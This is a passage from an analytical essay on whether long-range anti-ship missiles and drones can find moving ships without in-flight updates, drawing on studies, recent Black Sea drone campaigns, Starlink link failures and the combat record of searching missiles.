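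This study is probably the best published engineering support for the argument, but it is a simulation by a company that makes missiles, its "very long" range was 18 km, and it dealt mainly with vehicles. A tank is much harder to find among trees and buildings than a destroyer is on open water. However, the longest flight in the study was only six times as long as the shortest seeker range. For a missile with a 900 km flight and a 40 km seeker range, the ratio is more than 22.

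The study also offers some support for the opposing side. According to St. John and Hester, an in-flight update would allow cheaper, shorter-ranged seekers, but it would require extra equipment on the missile and in the network, and the crew could no longer fire and forget. They treated the long-range seeker and the update as competing uses of the same money.

### Estimates for China's anti-ship ballistic missile

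Researchers have published more precise figures for one of the fastest weapons, a version of China's DF-21 ballistic missile designed to hit American aircraft carriers. *China's Antiship Ballistic Missile* (Hagt and Durnin, 2009) surveys what Chinese engineers had written about it and uses the term "kill radius" for the distance that a ship can stray from its expected position and still be hit.

One Chinese study put the kill radius at about 20 km for a flight of roughly fifteen minutes. A carrier at 35 knots moves about 16 km in that time, so it could not escape. However, the study assumed accurate coordinates at launch, and the margin is only about 4 km. A carrier covers that distance in three and a half minutes, so it could escape if its reported position were older than that. Hagt and Durnin thought the fifteen-minute scenario was probably too optimistic if satellites had to supply the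 target's position.

Other Chinese studies gave larger figures. One gave 40 km, assuming the missile also received guidance in mid-flight, and another gave 100 km. For a ship moving at 35 knots, those figures would allow for sightings about 22 minutes and 78 minutes old. Estimates across the studies differ by a factor of five and seem to come from calculations and simulations rather than tests against ships, so they are weak evidence.

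The location error takes up much of this room. China's over-the-horizon radar could locate a ship only to within 20 to 40 km, according to Hagt and Durnin. If the radar report is 20 km off and the carrier then sails 16 km farther in the same direction, the carrier ends up 36 km from the aim point, outside the smallest kill radius and barely inside the middle one. They concluded that a 20 km radius would be enough only if the radar performed at its best and the carrier stood still.

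Satellites could provide better positions, but not often enough. China had at most 22 imaging satellites that might help, and only nine of those in low orbit were classified as military. A single satellite took between five and 29 days to pass directly over the same point near Taiwan again, though it could image the area much sooner by looking sideways. At least a dozen agencies owned or operated Chinese satellites, and the two authors doubted that the military could combine their data quickly in a crisis.

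Two years later Chandrashekar and colleagues, at the National Institute of Advanced Studies in Bangalore, were more impressed and judged that China had probably built a working system. They put the error at about 20 km for the radar alone and 25 km for all of China's sensors together. They thought the radar's error was too large to guide a missile to its target, so either a sensor on the missile had to find the carrier after launch or somebody had to locate it very precisely just before. They estimated how large the missile would have to be to carry its own radar and enough fuel to reach a moving ship, and photographs of the DF-21D closely matched their prediction.

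On this estimate, even a missile that arrives within a quarter of an hour has to find the ship with its own sensors, largely because of the error it starts with. But it only has to search a circle with a radius of 25 km, or about 2,000 square kilometres, which is less than one per cent of the area the drone would face. That circle can still contain many ships. Chandrashekar and colleagues noted that a carrier's escorts may spread out over a radius of 20 km and that a large tanker can resemble a carrier.

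Both estimates are more than fourteen years old, and Chinese sensors have very likely improved since. Better sensors would reduce the location error and the age of the data, but a carrier could still move just as far during the missile's flight.

Erickson and Yang noted in a footnote that continuous tracking might be unnecessary if the seeker's window were larger than the distance a carrier could travel between detection and launch, because the seeker could then cover the whole area by itself. This is the right test, but it should also count the carrier's movement during the missile's flight, which adds about 16 km at 35 knots.

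A faster missile has a smaller area to search because the ship has less time to move, but it also has less chance to search that area, which the calculations do not include. Filipoff pointed out that a ballistic missile in its final dive can look at only a limited stretch of ocean and has only moments to correct a mistake. A cruise missile that turns away from the wrong object may still have the fuel to keep looking.

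### Which weapons and delays need a search

A ship at 30 knots takes 22 minutes to travel 20 km, 43 minutes to travel 40 km, and an hour and 48 minutes to travel 100 km. For a seeker with one of these reaches to find the ship wherever it has turned, the data age plus the flight time must stay below the corresponding limit. These limits leave out location error, which shortens all of them.

A seeker reach of 40 km is generous for a missile that flies low and receives no signals from the ship. With that reach, a ballistic missile with a twelve-minute flight could use a sighting up to 31 minutes old, and a Tomahawk fired from 200 km away, which takes about 14 minutes, could use one nearly as old. Neither would need to do much more than switch on its seeker. The ship does move during these flights, but not far enough that either missile would have to hunt for it across the sea.

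At 830 km/h, a cruise missile covers about 600 km in 43 minutes. Beyond that distance, even a sighting made at launch is not enough, and the missile has to search or rely on the ship keeping its course. A drone flying at 185 km/h reaches the same limit after about 130 km. At most of the ranges that make such drones attractive, the ship can travel several times the distance needed to leave any plausible basket. Dead reckoning also helps drones less, because few ships hold one course for five hours.

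Once a sighting is more than about 45 minutes old, no weapon is certain to find the ship within 40 km of where it was seen, however fast the weapon flies. After three hours, the ship may have travelled four times that distance before anyone has fired.

These limits assume a ship moving at 30 knots in the least convenient direction for the missile. A 15-knot ship takes twice as long to cover the same distance, so the area it may be in after a given time is a quarter of the size. Many merchant ships and landing ships are slower than destroyers, so the premise is strongest for the fast warships that long-range missiles were mainly built to hit.

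An update during the flight restarts *T* from the new sighting. If a drone received a ship's current position ten minutes before arriving, the ship could move only about 9 km in the time left, even after a five-hour flight.

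## Whether updates reach weapons in war

A single update late in the flight would spare even a slow drone most of its search. The case for onboard search therefore depends heavily on whether updates may fail in war. They can fail either because the launching side loses sight of the ship or because it can still see the ship but cannot get a message to the weapon.

Suppose, for illustration, that at any moment there is an 80 per cent chance that some sensor has the ship in view and an 80 per cent chance that a message gets through to the weapon. One attempt at an update then succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, and at least one of two attempts succeeds 1 − 0.36² = 87 per cent of the time. A long flight allows many attempts, which makes it more likely that an update arrives. But the 87 per cent figure assumes that the failures are unrelated. If an enemy has shot down the relay, the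 second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. The weapon can still be updated if the link drops out for a few minutes, but not if it drops out for the whole flight.

### Watching a ship far from land

In *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific* (*International Security*, 2016), Biddle and Oelrich estimated how far from its coast China could stop ships from moving by about 2040. They assumed that China and the United States would both have mature sensors and missiles and that neither could outspend the other. They estimated about 400 to 600 km, much less than many American planners feared. Missiles can fly much farther than that, but the difficulty of seeing ships limits China's reach.

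Their reasoning starts with radar, because cameras need clear weather and a ship can avoid listening devices by keeping its transmitters off. Over-the-horizon radars are too coarse to aim a weapon. The article describes one with an antenna 2.55 km long that, at the distance from China to Japan's east coast, could only separate objects side by side if they were about 9.4 km apart. The radar therefore has to be high up to see far enough. The horizon is about 400 km away from an aircraft at 13 km altitude and about 500 km away from one at 20 km.

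A satellite can see much farther, but it follows a predictable path. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about five times as much energy as throwing it up to the same height, and a small object in the satellite's path can destroy it. Biddle and Oelrich put the cost of an interceptor at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost of the satellites then in use. A country that kept replacing its satellites would spend more each time than the enemy spent destroying them.

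Radar aircraft are easier to protect, but a radar gives away its position whenever it transmits. Its signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the target receives a much stronger signal than the radar does, and missiles can follow that signal to the aircraft. Fighters or warships could escort the aircraft, but they stand out against the sky or the sea. Missile launchers on land can hide among hills and buildings, which makes them the cheapest defence, but they cannot follow the aircraft out to sea. Biddle and Oelrich concluded that a radar aircraft could operate for long periods only within a few tens of kilometres of a defended coast.

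This 600 km limit is also roughly the distance beyond which a subsonic cruise missile fired from the shore can no longer rely on a fresh sighting at launch to find its target. The missile can often do without an update inside that distance, where surveillance should last. It needs an update more at longer range and is less likely to get one, which is a good argument for onboard search.

But the article is about controlling an area for weeks, and a missile needs much less. Biddle and Oelrich accepted that radar aircraft could make brief sallies beyond the limit and get back before an enemy responded, and that China could use drones and scattered sensors to harass distant shipping and sink some of it. One sally in the last 15 minutes of a missile's flight might be enough to update it.

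Newer satellites weaken the argument about cost. The article considered satellites weighing tens of kilograms, whose cameras could identify large ships in clear weather. It concluded that the attacker's cost advantage is smaller against smaller satellites but does not disappear. Since then, companies have launched thousands of small satellites. *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable*, a study by Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that the resilience of the commercial constellations supporting Ukraine showed the value of spreading a service over many satellites.

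That resilience is limited evidence because Russia, which destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in November 2021, is not known to have fired a missile at any of the satellites that help Ukraine. Most of those are also communications satellites, which don't look for ships. The radar satellites that the Space Force plans for tracking moving targets would be fewer and probably more expensive, so the old argument about cost may still apply to them.

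### Who found the Moskva

The sinking of the Russian cruiser Moskva on 14 April 2022 is the best-known recent case of a shore battery hitting a warship over the horizon. Ukraine said its Neptune missiles had hit the ship the day before. Russia's defence ministry blamed a fire that set off ammunition, and the ship then sank under tow in a storm, according to USNI News' *Russia Says Damaged Cruiser Moskva Sank Under Tow* (2022). American officials accepted the Ukrainian account, TWZ reported.

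Even the ship's position is uncertain. An American official placed the Moskva 60 to 65 nautical miles (about 110 to 120 km) south of Odesa when the fire started. Militarnyi's *US Didn’t Expect Ukraine to Sink Moskva, Report Says*, citing satellite radar images, puts the ship about 150 km from Odesa and 90 km from the nearest Ukrainian coast. The ship may have moved between the two observations.

Accounts of who found the ship differ more seriously. An unnamed Ukrainian source told Worldcrunch that Ukraine had no over-the-horizon radar at the time, but that low cloud trapped an ordinary radar's signal close to the water and carried it as far as the cruiser. Some weather lets radar follow the sea surface well past the usual horizon, so the story is plausible, but it rests on one side's anonymous account.

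Militär Aktuell, an Austrian defence magazine, assumed that NATO had passed on the Moskva's position, because NATO surveillance aircraft were flying regularly in the region. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby denied that the United States had supplied "specific targeting information" or taken part in the decision to attack. In 2025 the New York Times reported, citing a former senior American officer, that American officers had recognised the ship and named it during a routine call with their Ukrainian counterparts. According to Militarnyi, the Americans had not expected Ukraine to sink it.

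These accounts can all be partly true. Ukrainian radar may have detected a large ship, and American officers may have identified it. Kirby's denial is compatible with that, depending on what he meant by "specific".

The case is much less informative about updates during the flight. At a speed similar to the Tomahawk's, a missile covers 100 km in about seven minutes, and a ship at 30 knots can move less than 7 km in that time. A Neptune launched with the ship's recent position probably needed no update. But storms kept satellites with ordinary cameras from photographing the ship, according to TWZ. A radar satellite apparently captured it, but only after the attack.

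### Sea drones and Starlink

The clearest public cases of a lost link involve sea drones, small uncrewed boats that carry explosives and are steered remotely. Ukraine relied on Starlink, a satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to steer them.

On the night of 16 to 17 September 2022, Ukraine sent a group of these boats against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Each carried more than 100 kg of explosive, according to USM's *Details of the SBU operation against the Russian fleet*, which relays an account in The Atlantic by Ivan Lukashevich, the security service general in charge. His service had put two undercover agents on a commercial ship from Romania to help make sure Starlink worked near Crimea.

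The link failed when the boats were 70 km from the frigate Admiral Makarov, according to a participant quoted in Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024). The operators knew which ship they wanted and roughly where it was, but could no longer steer the boats to it. A deputy prime minister appealed to Musk without success. Two boats returned to base. The Maritime Executive's *Mysterious Uncrewed Vessel Washes Up in Russian-Occupied Crimea* reported that at least one washed up near Sevastopol, where photographs showed a flat panel on the stern that analysts thought might be a satellite antenna. Ukraine then modified its drones, according to Mazurenko's *First surface vessel attack on Crimea failed as Musk turned off connection* (2024).

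The participants say that Musk switched the service off, but in September 2023 he wrote that SpaceX had never activated Starlink in that area and that he had refused a request to do so. In both accounts, the boats had no link near their target and the attack failed.

Starlink can also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025 a software fault at SpaceX interrupted the service worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said it was down along the whole front. The outage lasted longer than a Tomahawk's longest flight, so a missile that relied on Starlink alone could have flown from launch to arrival without an update.

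Russia lost its Starlink access more abruptly. Its troops had been using smuggled terminals, and from early 2025 they fitted some to Shahed drones, which let operators stay in contact with the drones deeper inside Ukraine than any other technology did, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine eliminates Russian unmanned boats powered by Starlink, official says*. In February 2026 SpaceX introduced a "white list" of terminals allowed to work in Ukrainian territory, and the unregistered Russian ones stopped working overnight.

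Russia had planned a large sea drone campaign for 2026, but it collapsed after the cut-off, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, quoted him as saying that Starlink was "the only viable communication channel" for sea drones off the Ukrainian coast. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's sea drones run on smuggled Starlink* reported that Russia's own satellite links had failed or proved too unstable.

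The ban was not fully effective. In June 2026 Ukraine's defences destroyed three Russian sea drones near the Kinburn Spit, and Beskrestnov said that they carried Starlink terminals. There is no sign that the drones' links had failed.

In October, Russian boats apparently did much better. Three sea drones struck the container ship *Contship Jet* on 28 October, some 25 km off Bulgaria, as it sailed from Haifa to Constanța in Romania. *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO's doorstep, official says* (Cook, 2026) cites a NATO official who said intelligence had identified the drones as Russian, though Bulgaria's prime minister did not confirm this. A French patrol aircraft had spotted the boats about half an hour before the strike. All 18 of the ship's crew got off safely.

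The attack happened hundreds of kilometres from any coast that Russia holds, so it is unclear how the boats found the ship if, as Beskrestnov claimed, Russia had no long-range control except Starlink. Russian crews may have kept enough smuggled terminals working or found another link, or the boats may have been partly able to find a ship by themselves. The ship's crew may also have stopped it before leaving, in which case the drones may have hit a drifting target.

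Ukraine's naval drones also kept their reach. In July 2026 they hit two large tankers in the Black Sea, the Louise 1 and the Banda, according to Bloomberg's *Ukraine Hit Two Large Russia-Linked Oil Tankers in Black Sea*. Outside evidence supports Ukraine's account. Ambrey, a maritime intelligence firm, described two surface drones striking a tanker that matches the Louise 1, and tracking data showed the Banda unable to manoeuvre afterwards.

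In 2022, 2025 and February 2026, the link failed because of the company that ran the network. As far as is publicly known, enemy jamming caused none of these failures. Jamming may still be common, because a boat that loses its link to a jammer usually sinks or drifts without any public report. The best-documented cases are therefore weak evidence about what a capable enemy can do to a military link.

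### Flying drones against ships under way

In July 2026 Ukraine began a campaign of drone attacks on ships in the Sea of Azov and around Crimea. It claimed to have hit 147 vessels between 6 and 16 July (The Maritime Executive, *Ukraine's Tally of Russian Shipping Strikes Rises to 147*). Karazy and Peleschuk (2026), in *From steppe to sea, a Ukrainian drone unit hunts Russian ships*, put the total at more than 180 vessels and other targets in about three weeks. They watched a unit launch drones every couple of minutes from a field far behind the front, but could not verify the hits the unit claimed that day.

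The totals are hard to reconcile. Karazy and Peleschuk also wrote that Brovdi's forces had reported about six vessels a day, but 147 in eleven days is more than thirteen a day. Russian officials admitted to far fewer. According to Newsbomb's *Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, a Greek news report, Ukraine claimed more than nine tankers in one night early in the campaign, while the governor of Russia's Rostov region acknowledged two and said Russia had shot down seven drones.

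Still, the governor's admission is useful evidence, because he had no reason to invent it and he said the tankers were on their way to Rostov. Newsbomb also describes Ukrainian videos in which some ships try to escape at speed while others lie still. The independent Russian outlet Astra confirmed that two fuel tankers bound for Crimea never arrived. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that slow drones hit ships under way, though how many is uncertain.

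The videos also show that operators aimed at wheelhouses and cargo tanks, above the waterline. A drone that takes an hour to arrive cannot do this with a position set before launch, so either a person was watching through its camera near the end or software recognised part of the ship. The videos do not show which. The unit that released them chooses what to publish, so they also reveal little about how many drones lost their links and crashed into the sea.

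Distance is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Patrol Vessel, Cargo Ship and Port Infrastructure* reports that in May 2026 a Ukrainian drone attacked a Russian patrol ship in the Caspian Sea, about 800 nautical miles (1,480 km) from Ukraine. At a Shahed's speed, the flight would have taken about eight hours. Footage shows the ship firing at the drone as it approached from astern, but it is uncertain whether the drone did serious damage. Someone received that footage, which suggests but does not prove that a video link worked at nearly 1,500 km. The same report describes long-range drones carrying smaller Starlink-equipped drones on their wings.

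Russia has taken a different route with a version of the Shahed called the "Geran Seeker". Beskrestnov described how it works, as relayed by Kravtsev, in *Россия получила опасный "Шахед"*, a Russian-language report from Ukraine:

1. The drone carries several cameras and a mesh modem, which links it to its operator while it looks for a target.
2. The operator picks a target on the screen.
3. A small onboard computer then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

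According to Beskrestnov, jamming no longer protects the target once the operator has locked on from about a kilometre away. A propeller-driven Shahed covers that distance in about twenty seconds, and the jet-powered version most often used takes less. Lock-on therefore removes a weakness at the end of the flight, when the drone is closest to any jammer on or near its target. But this is still far from onboard reacquisition, because the operator needs a link throughout the search.

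Russian claims about the weapon go further than the examples support. Lenta.ru's *Удар умной «Герани» по судну показали на видео* (2026) described a defence ministry video of an attack in the Black Sea, in which a container ship appeared in a yellow box on the operator's screen. On the same day, Kondratyeva (2026), in *ВС РФ применили дрон "Герань-4 Сикер" с самонаведением*, quoted a ministry statement that two of these drones had struck a container ship in the port of Chornomorsk. This was probably the same ship, and if so, it was not under way.

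Better evidence came in the autumn. On 21 October Zvezda's *Дроны «Герань-4» нанесли удары по сухогрузам в Черном море* reported that the same type of drone had struck cargo ships out in the Black Sea, although Zvezda belongs to the Russian defence ministry. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian summary of the American network's reporting, cited shipping and security sources who said Russia had begun to use drones that could hit moving targets, often together with sea drones. These sources did not explain how much the drones did by themselves.

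### Iran, and the missing missile

All these cases involve boats and slow drones, most of them steered by people. None shows what happens when a long-range anti-ship missile loses its mid-course updates in combat, the event the argument concerns. A missile that loses its link and misses leaves little trace at sea, and the navy that fired it has strong reasons not to disclose the failure.

The United States probably fired its anti-ship Tomahawk in the 2026 fighting with Iran, but the evidence Sauer and Fabey assembled does not show whether any missile received an update.

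Even a full record might be only weak evidence of whether updates would reach missiles in a war with China. The Persian Gulf is at most about 340 km wide, so a Tomahawk could cross it in under half an hour. Iran also had much less ability than China to drive off American patrol aircraft or attack satellites. If updates reached missiles there, it would show that the link works under fire, but not that it would survive a stronger opponent.

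### How far this carries to a war with China

The main practical difference from Ukraine is that signals must cross open sea. Over Ukraine, a mesh modem can pass them between drones and ground stations a short distance apart. By the horizon formula, two drones flying at 1 km can be at most about 225 km apart before the Earth blocks the signal. A chain reaching 1,000 km out over the ocean would need at least four relays in between, all within reach of enemy ships and fighters. Satellites would have to relay most of the updates.

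Hvizda and colleagues examined which lessons from Ukraine might apply to a war between the United States and China, while warning that one war is only one data point. They expected some to carry over. They thought a struggle like the one over Ukraine, where neither side controls the air, could arise in the Indo-Pacific, whereas NATO would probably control the skies in a war with Russia. They also pointed to advances in disrupting command and control, which support the premise that updates will be unreliable.

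Some of their other findings point the other way. They recommended more work on large satellite constellations, which assumes that enough satellites would survive to be useful. They also noted that drones can loiter cheaply. A weapon that can wait near its target has more chances to receive a message, so a short outage does less harm. They evidently did not regard it as settled whether American forces could keep finding an enemy's surface forces in a heavily contested area, since they recommended that the Pentagon evaluate its concepts for doing so.

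Biddle and Oelrich wrote before the war, but their analysis gives a strong reason to doubt that the satellite lesson transfers. In their scenario both sides are willing to shoot down satellites, so neither can rely on them for long. A policy brief drawn from their article and published by Harvard's Belfer Center urged the United States to develop airborne alternatives for communications and navigation as well as surveillance. Starlink has survived a war in which the enemy did not try to shoot down its satellites. The size of its constellation would make it harder to destroy than the satellites Biddle and Oelrich had in mind, though its ground stations and software offer other targets, as the 2025 fault suggests.

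American forces would be less exposed to the failure that stopped the Ukrainian boats in 2022, because they have their own military links and contracts for the commercial ones. But deliberate attack would be a greater threat, and they might sometimes stay silent to avoid revealing a launching ship. The balance is a matter of judgement, but it seems reasonable to expect more interruptions than in Ukraine, some lasting a missile's whole flight.

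Whether updates reach a weapon also depends on where in the Pacific the fighting is. Taiwan lies well within 400 km of the Chinese coast, so land-based radars and defended aircraft on both sides could probably keep watching much of it. In the Philippine Sea, where missile flights are longest, an update would more often depend on a satellite or on an aircraft sent within range of the enemy fleet.

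## Which ships searching missiles have hit

A missile that receives no update in flight goes to the area where its target ship may be and homes on something it finds there. The US Navy deployed such a missile at sea in the 1980s, and navies have fired shorter-range missiles with seekers at each other since 1967. Records of the results are patchy, and hardly any of the recorded attacks involve a ship that sailed far during a long missile flight.

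### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile was the first of the Tomahawk family. According to a 2016 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, it arrived on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. Controllers could not contact it after launch, so near the end of its flight it searched the sea around the target ship's expected position.

That search cut the missile's range by about 44 per cent. Naval Gazing reports that it could have flown about 450 nautical miles (830 km), but that its effective range was only about 250 (460 km) because it needed fuel for the search. The nuclear version for land targets could fly much farther, 2,500 km according to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, but more because its lighter warhead left room for extra fuel than because it did not have to search.

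A ship at 30 knots can move about 31 km while a Tomahawk flies 460 km, so the missile could have a large area to search. Other ships were also in the area, so a missile that attacked the first ship it detected could easily hit the wrong one. The Tomahawk's designers therefore added a receiver for the intended ship's radar signals, which could help only if that ship was transmitting.

Congress's audit office, GAO, had foreseen the difficulty. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) cited the Navy's own evaluation of tests and fleet exercises in 1978. The Navy had found its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon "seriously limited", especially in identifying ships and judging damage after an attack. Ships and submarines had to borrow scarce aircraft or rely on remote sensors to do this work. The auditors added that nobody had officially approved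 the need for the missile and that the threat it was meant to counter was relatively low. GAO recommended that the defense secretary direct the Navy to establish test criteria.

In the Navy's 1980s simulation, only 12 per cent of these missiles hit the intended ship. Naval Gazing calls the result respectable because half the missiles hit enemy ships, which is a fair view for a fleet battle far from trade routes. But 6 per cent of the missiles, or one in ten of those that hit anything, hit a neutral ship. How bad that is depends on the traffic in the simulation, since the same number of neutral hits would be much worse in nearly empty water than in the English Channel.

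### The debate among officers

In the 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article on over-the-horizon targeting, Commander Cuccias, a former naval aviator, asked bluntly whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea, because nobody could see the target or tell whether neutral ships were close to it. He doubted the usual reassurances, since an enemy could destroy or jam the satellites, and listening for enemy radars would work only if the enemy switched them on and would not reveal other shipping. He also mocked the answer that other ships simply should not be there.

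Cuccias's remedy was to have a drone search with its radar for two hours, then descend to identify the likeliest ships with a camera. Only then would the task group launch. Aircraft or a ship would guide the missile in flight, so the Tomahawk would have had to be modified. Cuccias admitted that his plan would fail in a violent storm or with 100 ships in the search area, and asked whether any other plan would succeed.

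W.J.R., writing in The Submarine Review when the missile was new, criticized the Navy's plan for aiming it. If a submarine fires at a fixed point 200 miles away and the ship can turn, the missile has to search, so it loses the advantage of surprise and is easier to shoot down. W.J.R. wanted crews to track the ship first and aim at where it would be when the missile arrived. Confirming what a ship is usually takes several observations, which also show roughly where it is going.

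W.J.R. thought very little tracking would be enough. In his example, a coast watcher sees an enemy cruiser leave port, underwater listening posts get a bearing on a fast warship a day later, and a submarine hears a big, fast warship two days after that. The submarine could then fire without knowing the range and still have a good chance of a hit. This seems optimistic, because it assumes that all three reports concern the same ship and that no other ship lies along the missile's path. W.J.R. recognised the danger of hitting "wrong targets" and wanted a shore headquarters to control these shots, rather than letting submarine captains fire on their own authority, because the headquarters would know more about what else was at sea.

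Both writers thus wanted people to know more before launch. Neither put much faith in making the missile better at searching.

The Navy retired the missile in the early 1990s. According to the Naval Institute's 2016 article, it did so because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because a fast ship could move a significant distance while a subsonic missile was on its way. Naval Gazing also mentions the end of the Cold War, which removed the Soviet fleet the missile was built to fight. It is hard to say which reason mattered most. In 1994 the manufacturer began work on a Tomahawk with an imaging seeker that could attack both ships and land targets. The options included letting the seeker acquire targets itself and adding a link for redirecting the missile, but the programme proved too expensive and ended in 1996.

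### What the models predicted

Before the missile entered service, Nyland calculated how an attack would turn out if the attacker was unsure which ship was which (*Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, RAND, 1979). He concluded that this confusion limited the weapons more than the defenders' ability to stop sea-skimming missiles did. But if the close-in defences he had assumed were realistic, missiles would have to arrive together to overwhelm them, so defences were still a serious obstacle.

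*An Analytical High Value Target Acquisition Model* (Becker, 1986), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, calculates how often a missile would find one particular ship in a group. The model has one main ship, such as a carrier, with about eight escorts scattered at random within 12 nautical miles. The attacker knows the main ship's position only approximately. The missile takes a single look at a patch of sea and considers the ships in it from nearest to farthest. It has a 97 per cent chance of homing on the main ship when it considers that ship, and a 40 per cent chance of homing on each escort it considers.

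These inputs are invented, so the results are useful mainly for seeing how they change as the attacker's information gets worse. The first column is the standard deviation of the position error in each direction. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Error in the reported position | Main ship is in the patch searched | Missile then homes on it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) | 93% | 84% | 79% |
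| 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) | 62% | 78% | 48% |
| 9 nautical miles (17 km) | 16% | 65% | 11% |

Firing more missiles at the same point hardly helps with the largest error. With ten missiles, the chance that the main ship is in the patch rises only from 16 to 18 per cent, because they all search the same place. When the main ship is there, about five of the ten home on it and four to five on escorts in front of it.

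Becker admitted that ships scattered at random look more like merchant traffic in a sea lane than a naval formation. That makes the model more useful here, since it gives a rough idea of what happens when a missile has to find a warship among freighters. The table understates the danger to other ships because it leaves out missiles that home on an escort when the main ship is somewhere else. Becker thought this would usually be unlikely but did not calculate the probability.

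An appendix adds the main ship's movement. If *s* is the original position error, *v* the error in the ship's estimated velocity and *t* the time since the report, the new position error is:

√(*s*² + (*v* × *t*)²)

This is Cannon's formula without the weapon's own delivery error. Suppose *s* is 1.5 nautical miles and *v* is 10 knots, which is plausible if the captain may change course. The error then reaches 3 nautical miles after about 16 minutes and 9 nautical miles after about 53. In Becker's model, a single missile's chance of homing on the main ship would fall from 79 per cent to 48 per cent after 16 minutes and 11 per cent after 53. A Tomahawk would have flown only about 220 km in the first 16 minutes.

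The model leaves out any further searching after a missile's first look fails, so it is better evidence for why designers want onboard search than for how well such a search works. Searching a larger area would raise the figures in the second column but would also bring more of the wrong ships into view.

### Twenty-five years of combat

The most complete record of missiles fired in war comes from another Postgraduate School thesis, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994). Schulte looked for every anti-ship cruise missile fired in combat from 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, to 1992. He sorted the targets by whether they could defend themselves and whether they did.

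| Target | Missiles | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not defend itself | 63 | 57.5 | 91% |
| Could defend itself but did not | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Defended itself | 121 | 32 | 26% |

The half hit is a near miss that sank an Israeli fishing boat in 1970.

Defences made a very large difference in these figures, which seems to contradict Nyland. But Schulte found only one confirmed case of a defender shooting a missile down. Decoys, jamming and manoeuvre accounted for most of the other failures, so the missiles usually missed because they could not find the right ship. From the Falklands War of 1982 onwards, the hit rate against defended ships was higher, at 45 per cent, but that figure is based on only 20 missiles.

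The 91 per cent hit rate is weaker evidence that the missiles can find a particular ship than it appears. Of the 63 missiles, 53 were Exocets fired at tankers and freighters during the Iran–Iraq War, and 52 of those hit. The attackers were trying to stop oil exports, so almost any large tanker in the right waters was presumably an acceptable target.

On the night of 10 October 1973, Israeli missile boats fought Syrian ones off the port of Latakia. The Syrian crews kept large merchant ships between themselves and the Israelis and came out only to fire. The Israelis launched eight Gabriel missiles, of which three hit Syrian boats and two hit merchant ships. The next night, off Tartus, the Syrians sheltered behind merchant ships again. Four Gabriels hit missile boats and two hit a Russian merchant ship, which sank.

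Of the eleven Gabriels that hit anything in those two battles, four hit a merchant ship. Earlier that week the Israelis had fired 23 Gabriels in two other battles and 12 had hit, but Schulte mentions no hits on merchant ships in either. The missile and the crews' training were presumably much the same, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that merchant ships were in the way in the later battles. The ships' movement can hardly have mattered, because a Gabriel flew at most about 12 nautical miles (22 km). At a Tomahawk's speed that would take less than two minutes, and a ship at 30 knots moves about 1.5 km in that time.

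Schulte counts the four Gabriels as successful shots at defenceless targets, although the Israelis were fighting missile boats. Schulte also puts a Styx missile that hit a British merchant ship in Karachi in December 1971 in this category. The Indian boat that fired it had gone there to attack targets on shore, and its other Styx hit an oil tank. Five of the hits Schulte counted outside the Iran–Iraq War, about 8 per cent, were on merchant ships. That is close to the 10 per cent in the Navy's simulation, but the conditions were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

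The closest case to onboard reacquisition in Schulte's list happened in the Falklands War on 25 May 1982. Two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet at the first large ship on their radar, the British frigate *Ambuscade*. Her crew detected the launches and fired chaff, which produces false radar echoes. The missiles flew past the decoy, and both locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship that the British had converted to carry aircraft. Twelve people died and the ship later sank. Schulte counts the two missiles twice, as misses against the frigate and as hits on the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

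The decoys caused this result, and the frigate's movement contributed little. But the missiles still behaved as searching weapons do when the intended target is not where they expect it, and hit the next ship their seekers found. That ship was also British, so the hit still served Argentina, but the seekers would probably have homed in on a neutral freighter in the same place.

Some of the worst mistakes were human errors made before launch, which a better seeker would not have prevented. In 1986 American forces fired six Harpoons at Libyan targets and hit with three. Schulte thinks the others probably missed because the Libyans had tricked the Americans into shooting at ships that weren't there. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistook the American frigate *Stark* for an Iranian warship and fired two Exocets, which killed 37 sailors. In 1992 the American carrier *Saratoga* accidentally launched two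 missiles during a NATO exercise, and one hit a Turkish destroyer, killing five of her crew, including her captain.

### Accidents since 1988

Four later accidents also had different causes. In December 1988 an American fighter fired a Harpoon with a dummy warhead during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile homed on and hit the *Jagvivek*, an Indian merchant ship that had unexpectedly entered the test area, and killed a member of her crew.

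In July 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, fired missiles from the coast at the Israeli warship *Hanit*. One hit her and killed four sailors, and another hit a merchant ship farther out to sea. The *Hanit* was near the coast, so the flight was short and she cannot have moved far during it. The second missile may have missed her or never detected her before it hit the freighter, but it is unclear from public accounts which happened.

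In July 2016, the crew of a Taiwanese patrol ship accidentally launched a supersonic Hsiung Feng III missile during a drill in port. It flew roughly 75 km and went through the wheelhouse of a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three others. This is the clearest example of a seeker determining which ship is hit, because nobody had chosen a target and the missile's seeker found one.

In May 2020 an Iranian frigate hit the support ship *Konarak* with a missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, killing 19 sailors. Iran's military said the *Konarak* had been placing a practice target and had not moved far enough away from it.

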